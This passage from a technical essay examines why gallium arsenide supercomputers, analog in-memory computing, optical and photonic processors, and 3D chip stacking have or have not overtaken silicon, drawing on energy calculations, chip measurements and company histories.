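Cray hoped to overcome this by packing the chips extremely tightly. Work on the Cray-3 began in 1988 at Cray Research, the company he had founded in 1972. The goal was about 16 billion arithmetic operations per second, some 12 times the speed of the Cray-2, according to a history hosted online by EPFL, the Swiss technical university. Other teams at the company were designing silicon machines with similar performance, and management chose one of these, the C90. In 1989 Cray left with his project to start Cray Computer Corporation.

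Because gallium arsenide was unproven in supercomputers, Cray had to invest in the company that made his chips. The Computer History Museum's *Cray-3 CPU section* describes the Cray-3 as difficult to manufacture, with a clock speed of 474 megahertz and a peak of 15 billion operations per second. The only machine to reach a user went on loan to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in 1993. All its logic fitted into the top eight inches of the cabinet, but NCAR's *Cray Computer Corporation* records that it drew 90 kilowatts.

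By then the C90 had been on sale for about two years. It ran at around 240 megahertz, half the Cray-3's clock speed, but each of its 16 processors could complete four arithmetic operations per cycle, compared with two for a Cray-3 processor, so its peak was also about 16 billion operations per second. Silicon chips held more circuits than gallium arsenide chips, and Cray Research used the extra circuits to make up for silicon's slower switching.

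| | IBM's Josephson computer | Cray-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed promised at the start | At least 10 times a silicon computer, possibly 100 | About 12 times the Cray-2 |
| Speed advantage at or near shipping | About 3 times bipolar silicon, and shrinking (1983 forecast) | Twice the C90's clock speed, but no higher peak |

IBM compared its promised machine with the silicon of the time, while the Cray-3's target was relative to an older Cray. But buyers would have compared either machine with the latest silicon.

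Government spending on supercomputers fell after the Cold War, and the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Cray Computer Corporation found no buyers. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 1995. In the third quarter of that year, it wrote down its property and equipment by $11 million, which left its debts larger than its assets. A better market might have kept the company in business longer, but customers had little reason to prefer a fragile machine to a silicon one of the same speed.

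According to *Cray-3 and Cray-4 Range*, a history of the two machines, Cray expected to need another new material to replace gallium arsenide after the Cray-4, which he was already designing. Even if he had succeeded, two generations of computers would have been little time to recover the cost of a new manufacturing industry.

Gallium arsenide did succeed in radio and optical parts. Amplifiers in mobile phones, satellite receivers and radar sets use it because they need fast electrons but only a few transistors, so defects and expensive wafers matter much less. Its electronic structure also lets electrons release energy directly as light, which silicon does very poorly, so manufacturers use it for infrared LEDs and the lasers in CD players and short optical links.

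## Analog computing inside memory arrays

An analog computer represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, usually a voltage or a current, and does arithmetic through the physical behavior of its circuits. Its devices do not need to switch between 0 and 1, whereas IBM and Cray both wanted faster switches. Analog computers competed with digital ones for about three decades and lost. Several companies are now trying again, with circuits that do a neural network's multiplications inside the memory that holds its data. This can save a lot of energy, but converting the results back to digital form can use up the saving.

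### Why the first analog computers lost

*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes an analog computer as a set of separate elements that each perform one operation, such as adding, multiplying or integrating over time. The user programs it by connecting the elements so that their voltages obey the same equation as the problem. Simulating radioactive decay, for example, requires only an integrator whose output returns to its input through a multiplier, and the answer appears as a voltage that decays in the same way. These machines were fast because all the elements work at once without waiting for instructions. Engineers used them into the 1970s, especially to simulate aircraft.

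Analog computers had to be rewired for each new problem, whereas a digital computer only had to load another program. Precision was also hard to increase. Even good analog components were accurate only to about one part in 10,000, and each stage passed its errors on to the next. A digital switch turns a slightly wrong voltage back into a clean 0 or 1. To gain a decimal digit, a digital computer needs three or four more bits, while an analog one needs components that are ten times more accurate.

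In theory, analog and digital computers can compute the same functions. Ulmann and colleagues cite a recent proof that the amount of memory a digital computer uses corresponds to how precisely an analog computer must maintain its voltages. Adding memory has proved much easier than increasing precision.

### How an array multiplies

Running a trained neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices by vectors. The matrix holds the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the vector holds the current inputs. Digital chips use little energy for the arithmetic, but they must first fetch the weights from memory. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) gives the efficiency of a digital 8-bit circuit as 5 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, so together they take 0.4 picojoules. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) models reading a separate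 memory chip at 3.97 picojoules per bit, or about 32 picojoules for an 8-bit weight. Fetching a weight thus takes about 80 times as much energy as using it once. Data centres reduce the energy per use by applying each weight they fetch to many users' inputs, but a robot or a phone usually has only one user.

An analog array leaves the weights where they are. It is a grid of memory cells, and the conductance of each cell (how easily it passes current) stores one weight. The inputs are voltages on the rows. The current through a cell equals voltage times conductance, and the currents that flow into the same column wire add up. With two rows and two columns, and conductances in microsiemens (µS), it works like this:

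| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 volts | 20 µS passes 2 microamps | 10 µS passes 1 microamp |
| Row 2, at 0.2 volts | 30 µS passes 6 microamps | 40 µS passes 8 microamps |
| Total current | 8 microamps | 9 microamps |

The totals, 8 and 9, are the product of the matrix and the vector. A digital circuit would need four multiplications and two additions, but the array does them all in one step, and a larger array does more in the same step. Photonic processors do the same with light. In a chip that IBM built with the memory maker Micron, each array does 131,072 multiplications in 360 nanoseconds. Conductances cannot be negative, so designers store each weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells. The IBM chip uses four cells per weight, which allows negative inputs as well.

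### The price of precision

The rest of the computer is digital, so the array needs analog-to-digital converters to measure its column currents. The converters account for up to 60 per cent of the energy used in recent chips, according to *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025).

Each added bit of resolution halves the gap between the voltages that must be told apart, so the noise must halve too. Heat makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate, and the fluctuation shrinks only with the square root of the capacitance. Halving it therefore takes four times the capacitance, which takes four times the energy to charge. Once noise is the limit, each added bit quadruples the energy of a conversion. Smaller transistors help little, because the noise limit sets the capacitance regardless of transistor size. The energy used by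 a digital multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 8 to 9 bits takes only about 27 per cent more.

Representing a column's total exactly takes many bits. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) gives the example of a column with 256 cells that each store one of 32 levels. Even if every input is 0 or 1, the total has about 8,000 possible values, which take 13 bits to distinguish.

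Suppose an 8-bit conversion takes 2 picojoules, an invented figure. A digital circuit would need 102 picojoules for the column's 256 products, at 0.4 picojoules each.

| Converter resolution | Energy per conversion (picojoules) | Share of the digital circuit's energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 2 | 2% |
| 9 bits | 8 | 8% |
| 10 bits | 32 | 31% |
| 11 bits | 128 | 125% |
| 13 bits | 2,048 | about 2,000% |

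At 11 bits, the converter alone uses more energy than the arithmetic it replaces. Many arrays also take inputs one bit at a time, so an 8-bit input requires eight conversions per column. For these arrays, the energy saving disappears between 9 and 10 bits.

Designers therefore use coarse converters and accept some error. Neural networks tolerate this unusually well, and many now run on 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. This is the main reason analog computing has a better chance today than it had in the 1970s. Reducing a converter from 8 bits to 6 cuts its energy use by up to a factor of 16, while the same reduction in a digital multiplier cuts it by less than a factor of two. But digital chips also save energy on memory access, because a 4-bit weight takes half as much energy to fetch as an 8-bit one. Kavishwar and Shanbhag also show in simulation that a converter can sometimes manage with 3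 fewer bits if its range is matched to the sums that actually occur.

### Drift, and the work left for digital circuits

The stored weights are also inexact, because programming sets a cell's conductance only approximately and the conductance then drifts. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated arrays of resistive memory with 6-bit converters one day after programming. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 84.5 to 37.4 per cent, and that of Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, fell from 74.4 to 27.0 per cent.

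The usual remedy is to retrain the network with simulated analog errors, which takes a lot of computation. Karfakis and Gupta instead subtract the average input and mix the weights with one another before storing them, so that a few large values no longer set the range for the rest. Digital circuits undo the mixing afterwards. This restored accuracy to 82.9 and 72.2 per cent without retraining. If real arrays behave like the simulated ones, good engineering can mostly remove the problem of drift.

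Temperature also changes the currents. Elektroniktidningen's *Genidraget bakom analoga AI-kretsen* describes how Mythic, an American analog chip maker, feeds the temperature into the network as an extra input and trains the network under different conditions.

Analog arrays are poorly suited to other neural-network computations. In a language model, attention multiplies matrices that change with every input, so there are no fixed weights to store. Training constantly changes the weights, which wears out the cells, and *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) adds that training is less tolerant of noise. Analog arrays are therefore mainly useful for running already-trained networks.

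Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that matrix multiplication is 95 per cent of the problem and that the company needs a digital partner for the rest. If matrix multiplication also uses 95 per cent of the energy, cutting its energy use 100-fold would reduce the total only 17-fold. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) evaluates one language model with all of its computation in analog and reports by far the best energy efficiency, but also the lowest speed and the worst accuracy.

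### Measured chips against digital ones

There seem to be no independent measurements of recent analog chips, so the best figures come from the teams that built them. The most informative are in *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of the IBM and Micron chip. The team bonded a logic chip to a wafer of flash, the kind of memory used in solid-state drives, and ran an image classifier with 11 million weights on it. The chip did the weight multiplications and software did the rest. The classifier was 95.96 per cent accurate on a test with ten kinds of object, compared with 96.39 per cent in software alone. On a harder test with a hundred kinds, it was 76.6 per cent accurate, compared with 79.8 per cent in software.

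Narayanan and colleagues also compare their chip with earlier ones and, to their credit, include a digital chip that beats it on efficiency:

| Chip | Process | Weights stored | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic, analog flash (2022) | 40 nm | 80 million | 5.2 |
| IBM, analog phase-change memory (two chips, 2023) | 14 nm | 9 million and 4 million | 20 and 9.8 |
| Analog resistive memory (2025) | 65 nm | 66,000 | 20.7 |
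| IBM and Micron, analog flash (2026) | 14 nm | 25 million | 4.2 |
| Digital arithmetic within SRAM (2026) | 16 nm | 131,000 | 62.8 |

The digital chip is 15 times as efficient as the new analog one and uses 8-bit weights, while the analog chip's errors limit it to the equivalent of 3- to 4-bit weights. But the digital figure leaves out the energy for loading new weights, which a chip with room for only 131,000 of them must do constantly. At the 32 picojoules per weight calculated above, the digital chip is more efficient only if it uses each weight about 70 times before replacing it. A data centre can do that by serving many users at once, but a device with one user often can't. The estimate is rough, since newer memory takes less energy to read and the digital chip could also use shorter weights.

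As with the Cray-3, the size of the advantage depends on which silicon chip is used for comparison. *IMC-CLINIC* compares a 2018 digital circuit that achieves 5 TOPS/W with a 2024 analog design that achieves 128 at the same 28-nanometre node. That is a 26-fold advantage, but the analog design is six years newer. The digital chip in the table is more than 12 times as efficient as the 2018 circuit, and its finer process probably explains only part of the gain. The chip also does its arithmetic inside the memory. Digital designers have thus adopted in-memory computing, which reduces data movement, without the analog arithmetic that needs converters. This looks more like a sailing-ship effect than anything in the Josephson case, although digital designers had enough reason to reduce data movement even without analog rivals.

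Between 2023 and 2026, the number of weights per square millimetre on the IBM chips rose more than 70-fold, or about six doublings in three years. Such easy early progress would be expected if the new paradigm had reset diminishing returns to research, but most of the gain came from using stacked flash cells, which the memory industry had spent years developing for storage. Energy efficiency also fell. The converters and other support circuits now need about 20 times the area of the flash cells, so denser memory alone would not make the chip much smaller.

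Commercial figures are harder to interpret. EnCharge AI, which grew out of research at Princeton, announced its EN100 chip in May 2025. The chip multiplies using charge on capacitors instead of currents through resistive cells. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, calculates from the published specifications that the whole chip achieves about 24 TOPS/W, while EnCharge's chief executive cites 150 for the matrix multiplication alone in published chips. If the EN100's own arrays reach 150, about five-sixths of its energy goes to everything else. Computing in memory is meant to avoid moving weights, but to run a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, the EN100 would have to stream them from separate memory, which would limit it to about 10 tokens (word fragments) per second.

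Some new analog chips solve matrix equations instead of multiplying. The circuit settles into a state that satisfies the equation, and the chip reads out the answer. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* reports that Anatrix solved an equation in under 100 nanoseconds on its AX100, in its own tests. *Китай представил чип, способный обойти GPU в сотни раз по эффективности* (2026) reports that the Peking University research behind the chip reduced the error from about one part in a hundred to one in ten million, so analog arithmetic can be precise, at least for some problems.

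### What became of the companies

According to the Splitting Infinity blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, most analog computing companies have failed or switched to digital logic. The post doesn't name any, but enough is known about several companies to test the claim.

Syntiant, founded in California in 2017, is the clearest case in its favour. It planned to multiply with analog currents in flash cells. In *CEO interview*, its chief executive, Kurt Busch, told Clarke that detecting 256 levels in a cell designed for two was difficult, and that the effect of temperature was worse. Syntiant went digital in 2019 and has since shipped tens of millions of processors. TechInsights' *Ambient Scientific* notes that Syntiant's digital chip for recognising spoken keywords uses about 140 microwatts, a tenth of what a competing analog chip from Ambient Scientific needs.

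Ambient sent out samples of an earlier analog chip in late 2020 and planned to start production in 2021, but TechInsights believed it had postponed production. The company was still promoting analog processors in Embedded Computing Design's *Analog Matrix Computing* (October 2025).

By its own count, Mythic had raised $165 million by May 2021, but it reportedly ran out of money in November 2022. It raised another $13 million the following March, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Startup Funding Q4 2025* lists a further $125 million. The company remains committed to analog. In GlobeNewswire's *Mythic® Selects memBrain™ Technology from Silicon Storage Technology®* (2026), it promises 120 TOPS/W for its next chips, compared with about 8 TOPS/W, by its own figures, for the M1076 chip it introduced in June 2021.

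The others are at an earlier stage. EnCharge has raised more than $144 million but has announced no shipments and published no price or benchmarks. TetraMem, which uses resistive memory, has designed a 12-nanometre chip and sent it for manufacture. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) gives the chip's target efficiency as 50 to 80 TOPS/W. Anatrix finished designing the AX100 only in October 2026.

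Of these six companies, one switched to digital, one ran out of money and recovered, and the other four are still developing analog chips. Taken literally, the claim is false for this group. But the group is small and probably makes the industry look more successful than it is, because companies that closed early leave few records. None of the five that stayed with analog appears to have reported sales close to Syntiant's. The evidence better supports TechInsights' narrower claim that many analog companies develop impressive test chips that never reach production.

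## Optical computing in the 1980s and photonic processors today

Light can do the same matrix multiplications as an analog memory array, and several companies now build processors that use it this way. In the 1980s researchers tried to build digital computers whose switches received and sent light beams instead of electric currents, and Bell Labs demonstrated a small one in 1990. Neither approach has displaced silicon, but light now carries the data in many of the connections between electronic machines.

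### What light does well and badly

To send a bit along an electrical wire, a transistor must charge the whole wire to the signal voltage, so a longer wire takes more energy. As Miller (2010) explains in *Are optical transistors the logical next step?*, a light beam only has to charge the detector at the far end, so the energy hardly depends on the distance. Beams can also cross without disturbing each other, and many colours can share one glass fibre.

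Multiplication and addition are also easy to do with light. If a beam of brightness 0.8 passes through a modulator, a kind of adjustable shutter, that lets half the light through, it comes out with brightness 0.4. A detector adds up the brightness of all the beams that reach it. An N by N grid of modulators does N² multiplications at once but needs only N inputs and N outputs. In a 16 by 16 grid, each conversion between electrical signals and light serves 8 multiplications, and in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid it serves 500. Even a plain lens can perform a Fourier transform, a useful operation that breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. The transform of the light pattern entering the lens appears at its focus.

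Logic is much harder, because one signal has to control another and light beams pass through each other. In some materials a strong beam changes how a second one travels, but the effect is weak. *An optical transistor of the nonlinear resonant structure*, a January 2026 proposal, criticises earlier designs that would need about a million watts of light.

Optical parts are also large, because light does not fit easily into a space smaller than its wavelength, which is nearly half a micrometre inside silicon. Light cannot stand still, so the simplest optical memory is a loop of fibre, in which each bit takes up about 2 centimetres at 10 billion bits per second. A kilobyte would need 160 metres of fibre, and the light would fade as it circulated.

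### The Bell Labs processor

Early optical logic devices gave off too much heat to compete with transistors, and *Optical logic and the self electro-optic effect device (SEED)*, a 1984 Bell Labs paper, still named this as a major obstacle. David Miller, then at Bell Labs, had invented a switch that used far less power. The SEED contains quantum wells, layers of gallium arsenide so thin that a voltage across them changes how much light they absorb. A later version, the symmetric SEED, connects two such devices in series and works as follows:

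1. One beam falls on each device. The two beams together carry one bit, for example 1 if the left beam is brighter and 0 if the right one is.
2. The brightly lit device tends to pass more current. But the same current has to flow through both, so voltage shifts from the brightly lit device to the other one.
3. With less voltage across it, the brightly lit device absorbs more light, which shifts still more voltage. The pair snaps into a state in which one device is dark and the other nearly clear.
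4. Two strong beams of equal power then read the state. They come out as one bright and one dim beam, which can be stronger than the beams that set the switch.

Only the ratio of the two beams' power matters, so the laser's power can drift without changing the bit. *Symmetric Self-Electrooptic Effect Device*, published in 1989, presents this tolerance as the main advantage over earlier optical switches. The device receives and sends signals as light but uses electric charge to switch.

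The devices were not hard to make in quantity. *A 2 Kbit Array of Symmetric Self-Electro-optic Effect Devices*, also from 1989, reports a chip with 2,048 of them, only one of which failed a basic test. Switching a device took 0.8 to 2.5 picojoules of light, and the fastest switched in a nanosecond.

In January 1990 Bell Labs showed the press a processor built from these switches, lasers, lenses and mirrors. *Optical digital processor using arrays of symmetric self-electrooptic effect devices* (Prise, Craft and colleagues, 1991) describes four arrays of 32 devices, joined in a loop by light beams. The processor could pass bits along a row and decode a simple code, with a clock speed of up to 1 megahertz. Intel's 486, introduced in 1989, had 1.2 million transistors and ran at 25 megahertz.

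The processor's clock ran a thousand times slower than its switches could operate. According to *Optical Digital Computers*, a Bell Labs status report from February 1990, researchers had run the gates at 2 gigahertz, but this took so much laser power that they could not drive a large array at that speed. At 0.8 picojoules per operation, 2,048 devices switching a billion times a second would absorb 1.6 watts of light. A million devices would absorb 800 watts, and the laser would have to supply more to make up for losses in the lenses.

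Forecasts for the technology went far beyond what the prototype could do. The Los Angeles Times reported in *AT&T Unveils Laser-Based Prototype Chip* (1990) that scientists at AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, said it could eventually make computers and telephone networks at least 10,000 times as capable. Alan Huang, who led the five-year project, expected the first uses in telephone switches and parts of supercomputers, and thought whole computers could be built around optical chips by the turn of the century. The US Defense Department also funded optical computing research in the 1980s, partly through its missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative. As in IBM's Josephson project, the motive was a presumptive anomaly, since silicon was still improving quickly.

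Some colleagues were scathing about the work, and others disputed who deserved credit for it. The Scientist's *Alan Huang Lights Up Bell's Computers* reports that Stuart Personick, a vice president of the telephone research company Bellcore, interrupted one of Huang's talks to call it nonsense and then walked out. Desmond Smith of Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, where four of the Bell Labs scientists had worked, told Tech Monitor that he had already published as much as 70 per cent of what AT&T was announcing.

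The physicists Rolf Landauer and Robert Keyes of IBM raised a more basic objection. A computer has too many switches to adjust individually, and the switches differ from one another, age and pick up noise. Digital transistor circuits tolerate this because they correct small errors at every stage, but most optical switches worked only near a carefully tuned operating point.

### Miller's criteria for an optical transistor

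Miller turned such objections into a list of six requirements, the first four of which he took from a 1985 article by Keyes.

| Requirement | What it means | Why light makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Cascadability | The output of one switch can operate the next | Wavelength, beam shape and pulse shape must all match |
| Fan-out | One output can operate at least two further switches | The switch has to amplify, and many optical effects are too weak |
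| Logic-level restoration | Each switch cleans up the signal | The beam and pulse can degrade as well as the brightness |
| Input/output isolation | Reflections into the output do not act as inputs | Most nonlinear optical effects do not block them |
| No critical biasing | No switch needs precise adjustment | Devices that rely on interference need exact distances |
| Logic level independent of loss | A weakened signal still means the same | Beams lose different amounts of power on different paths |

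In 2010 Miller thought that only one device, the symmetric SEED, had apparently ever met these requirements well enough for large systems. His former colleagues at Bell Labs had used it to build a switching network with more than 60,000 light beams, according to Stanford University's *Optical logic?*. However, the switch was not competitive on energy use.

In the late 1980s, silicon's switching energy was already close to the SEED's figure, though that figure leaves out the electrical energy and the losses of the laser. A CMOS gate running at 5 volts and driving about 50 femtofarads used roughly a picojoule (an estimate from the formula for CMOS power). By 2010 silicon needed only about a femtojoule, a thousandth as much. Transistors had become smaller and worked at lower voltages, whereas a SEED has to be large enough to catch a beam of light.

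Miller expected future transistors to use tens of attojoules, the energy of only a few hundred photons. He also thought the supposed speed advantage of optical switches rested on a misunderstanding. Transistors can already switch in picoseconds, but heat limits clock speeds, so a faster switch helps only if it also uses less energy.

### Processors that multiply with light

Today's photonic processors avoid most of these requirements because they do not use light for logic. They use light to multiply a matrix by a vector, convert the result into electrical signals and do almost everything else with transistors. The light goes through one stage and stops at a detector, so it never has to operate another optical switch.

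Two companies described such processors in Nature in April 2025. The American company Lightmatter put six chips into one package, with four 128-by-128 grids. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. It runs standard neural networks without retraining them. It contains a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors, some of which keep each photonic component stable as the temperature changes. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip introduced in 2020, has 54 billion transistors.

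The best outside assessment comes from Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher in Jena, quoted in heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. He calculated that Lightmatter's processor was three times as fast as Nvidia's A100 and ten times as energy-efficient, and about as fast as Nvidia's next chip, the H100. However, his ratios match Nvidia's ratings for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, in which the A100 performs 19.5 trillion operations per second. AI programs mostly use the A100's special matrix circuits, which are rated at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second for 250 to 400 watts. On that basis, the A100 is nearly five times as fast as the photonic processor and about equally efficient, at roughly 1 trillion operations per second per watt.

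Chemnitz also said that Lightmatter had disclosed too little for a conclusive judgement. Lightmatter describes its processor's accuracy as close to that of 32-bit digital chips, but heise online reports that this depends on the task. The processor reached 90 per cent of a conventional chip's accuracy in classifying images, and just under 30 per cent in answering ordinary-language questions.

The second processor, Lightelligence's PACE, has more than 16,000 photonic components and a 64 by 64 grid, and it solves optimisation problems in which each variable takes one of two values. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, describes how light multiplies the current guess by a matrix, electronics compare each result with a threshold to produce a new guess, and the process repeats until the guess stops changing. Dumé also reports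 that PACE can solve one kind of problem in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best systems based on graphics processors (GPUs). But Scimex's *Computer chips that process at the speed of light* gives the same factor for a comparison with small photonic circuits. If the GPU comparison is right, the GPU took 2.5 microseconds, about as long as a GPU needs to start any task. The advantage may therefore shrink on larger problems.

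Microsoft's analog optical computer keeps the signal analog while it computes. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes the machine, which is built from 16 tiny LEDs, liquid-crystal panels that hold the weights, and rows of 16 light detectors. Analog circuits do the steps that light cannot and send the result back to the LEDs. Each trip round this loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the machine repeats it until the values settle. Noise matters less than in most analog computers because each trip pulls the values back towards the answer.

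The machine holds 256 weights, or 4,096 if it handles them in batches. In tests on images of handwritten digits and clothes, it gave the same label as a digital simulation of itself 99.8 per cent of the time. But an ordinary digital layer first reduces each image from 784 numbers to 16, and that layer has 12,544 weights. The machine also found the best way to settle a batch of 46 financial transactions. Kalinin and colleagues ran their most impressive demonstration in simulation, reconstructing a brain scan with over 200,000 variables.

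Their headline figure of 500 TOPS/W, compared with at most 4.5 for leading GPUs, is a projection too. It assumes a machine with 100 million weights that performs 400,000 trillion operations per second on 800 watts. The existing machine performs 512 operations every 20 nanoseconds, or about 26 billion per second, so the projected one would be about 16 million times as fast. It would also suit only networks that repeat the same calculation until the result stops changing, and few AI products use such networks.

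Neurophos, a Texas company, is trying to make the optical parts much smaller. Its chief executive, Patrick Bowen, says standard silicon modulators are about 2 millimetres long, too long for a large grid. Jacobs, in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power*, reports that Neurophos plans a 1,000 by 1,000 grid in about 25 square millimetres, or 5 by 5 micrometres for each modulator. The company projects 470,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for 1 to 2 kilowatts. One grid running at the planned 56 gigahertz would do 112,000 trillion, so the projected total would take about four grids, although Jacobs reports that only one fits on each die.

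Neurophos raised $110 million in January 2026 from investors that included Microsoft's venture fund, as Bloomberg reported in *Bill Gates’ Fund Leads $110 Million Funding in Chip Upstart*. It has since shown parts of the optical core in silicon, according to Harold's *Neurophos*, but it does not expect to ship processors before 2028, and even then it expects to ship only thousands. XPU.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* notes that the company has withheld details of the material its modulators depend on.

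The German company Q.ANT has gone furthest in getting its processors to customers, with installations at two German supercomputing centres and a pilot at the cloud provider IONOS. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich has tested Q.ANT's second-generation chip, which is as close to an independent measurement as any of these companies offers. Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) reports that, compared with the company's first-generation chip, it is over 50 times as fast at matrix multiplication and uses a sixth of the energy for typical work. These figures do not show how the chip performs against a GPU.

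Q.ANT's claims about conventional chips have varied during 2026:

| Date | Claimed energy advantage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March | Up to 90 times | What photonic computing "can enable" |
| May | Up to 30 times | The company's internal tests |
| June | 30 times | A target for the photonic circuit alone |
| November | 4 to 5 times | Simulation of photonic chips working with CPUs and GPUs |

The May figure comes from Q.ANT's announcement of the IONOS agreement (2026), and the June figure comes from a Q.ANT release about generative AI (2026). The last figure is the most relevant to buyers because it covers the whole system. Q.ANT's chief executive, Michael Förtsch, stressed that the company had not yet achieved that figure on real hardware, according to *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера*, a Russian report on the pilot (2026).

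That month Q.ANT also ran a language model on a photonic processor connected to an AMD GPU. The processor used light to compute a Fourier transform, which replaced one of the computationally demanding parts of the attention mechanism. *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026), a report on the demonstration, points out that the announcement gave no comparative figures for speed or energy. In *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light*, Peddie (2026) expects commercial systems in the second half of 2027.

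### What has changed since the 1980s

Neural networks have created a large market for matrix multiplication, so an optical processor no longer has to do logic to be useful. But having neural networks as an application was not enough on its own. Researchers had already built optical neural networks by the 1990s, and these failed to progress, which *Photonic advantage of optical encoders* attributes partly to bulky components that had to line up precisely.

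Chip factories can now print those components in fixed positions on silicon. Lightmatter and Lightelligence both used standard CMOS manufacturing, and Q.ANT's chips need only 90-nanometre features, which many older factories can produce. According to Lightmatter, the energy that photonic computing uses rises at least exponentially with precision, so AI's move to lower precision also helps, as it does for analog memory arrays.

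Matrix size remains a problem. *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, finds that experimental photonic processors usually handle matrices with tens to hundreds of rows, while AI chips routinely handle thousands. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) presents an academic processor with nine inputs and three outputs. Converters, which are already a burden in analog memory arrays, fill over half the chip in some photonic designs, according to *What is next for LLMs?*. There is also no practical optical replacement for a computer's main memory, so the weights still have to come from electronic chips.

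In larger grids, each conversion would serve more multiplications. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, expect speed and efficiency to improve rapidly with scale for similar reasons, though they work for Lightelligence. Q.ANT's 50-fold gain in one generation, more than five doublings, also suggests that easy improvements remain. But it is little help in predicting when photonic processors will overtake digital ones, which are also improving.

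### Optical links between electronic chips

The Bell Labs researchers came to think light was best used to connect electronic circuits. Lightmatter has also moved toward optical links, and now introduces its own photonic processor by saying that today's problem is connecting millions of chips. Optical links are an easier market to enter because they compete with copper wires instead of transistors. They also need far fewer optical devices than a general-purpose computer would, according to Communications of the ACM, and an operator can replace one cable at a time.

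Data centres already used optical links between cabinets by 2010, and the industry is now moving them closer to the processors. *NewPhotonics and Tower begin high-volume shipments of laser-integrated, serviceable optical engine PICs* (Semiconductor Today, September 2026) reports that the two companies were shipping optical chips for AI data centres in volume. These chips carry 800 billion to 1.6 trillion bits per second, and the companies plan a 6.4 trillion version that sits next to the processor's package. Lightmatter showed four racks of what it calls production hardware in 2025, according to its own history, *Building What Comes Next*. Intel and Nvidia are also working on processors that compute electronically and exchange data by light, though signals inside the chip still travel through metal.

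With optical links, the same transistors still do all the switching, so the links are neither a new paradigm nor a sub-paradigm of CMOS. Like the mercury memories of the first stored-program computers, they let fast switches spend less time waiting for data.

The gain could still be large. If moving data between chips took half of a system's energy, links that used no energy would double its efficiency. If it took 80 per cent, they would raise efficiency fivefold, or by 2.3 doublings. After that one-time gain, any further saving would have to come from the chips themselves. Engineers can also make links carry more data by adding colours of light to each fibre, but this speeds up a computer only while its processors are waiting for one another.

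## Stacking transistors and chips in three dimensions

Stacking shortens the distance between chips, rather than making it matter less as optical links do. Engineers can stack finished chips, stack the two transistors of a CMOS pair, or build new layers of transistors on top of old ones. Stacking has greatly increased the capacity of flash memory since 2013. In processors, which give off far more heat, it will probably yield only a few doublings.

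### Three techniques called 3D

In chip stacking, a factory finishes each chip separately and then bonds one on top of another. AMD sells processors with extra cache memory attached this way. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) gives the spacing between connections as about 50 micrometres for ordinary solder bumps and 1 to 9 micrometres for copper pads bonded directly together. Reducing the spacing from 50 micrometres to 1 raises the number of connections per square millimetre from 400 to a million.

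A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks transistors within the smallest circuits. The n-type and p-type transistors of a CMOS pair normally sit side by side with a gap between them, but a CFET puts one above the other.

In monolithic 3D, the factory finishes a layer of transistors and wires, then makes new transistors on top of it. No separate chip has to line up with the one below, so the layers can have many more connections. (Engineers also speak of a "monolithic CFET", which only means that they make both transistors of the pair in one sequence of steps.)

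### What stacking gains

A square chip of 100 square millimetres is 10 millimetres wide. Splitting it into two equal stacked layers reduces the width to 7.1 millimetres, so the wires that cross it are 29 per cent shorter and sending a bit along them takes 29 per cent less energy. If wires account for half of the chip's energy use, splitting it saves about 15 per cent of the total.

Memory gains more from stacking, because it can connect to the processor across its whole area instead of along an edge. *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) describes eight memory layers, each on silicon about 3 micrometres thick, stacked on one logic layer. The stack moves about 0.25 trillion bits per second per square millimetre, so 100 square millimetres would carry about 3 terabytes per second.

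Stacking also puts more transistors on the same footprint, but that count can be a misleading measure of progress. Huawei counts bonded layers as an increase in transistor density. More Than Moore objects that five bonded chips hold five times as many transistors simply because they contain five times as much silicon.

### The heat limit

Heat has to leave a stack through its outer surface, which does not grow when layers are added. The heat per unit of area is

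power per area = layers × operations per second in each layer × energy per operation / footprint

Suppose a layer of 100 square millimetres performs 100 trillion operations per second at 1 picojoule each. It gives off 100 watts. If the chip gets half a degree hotter for each watt, it runs 50 °C hotter than its coolant.

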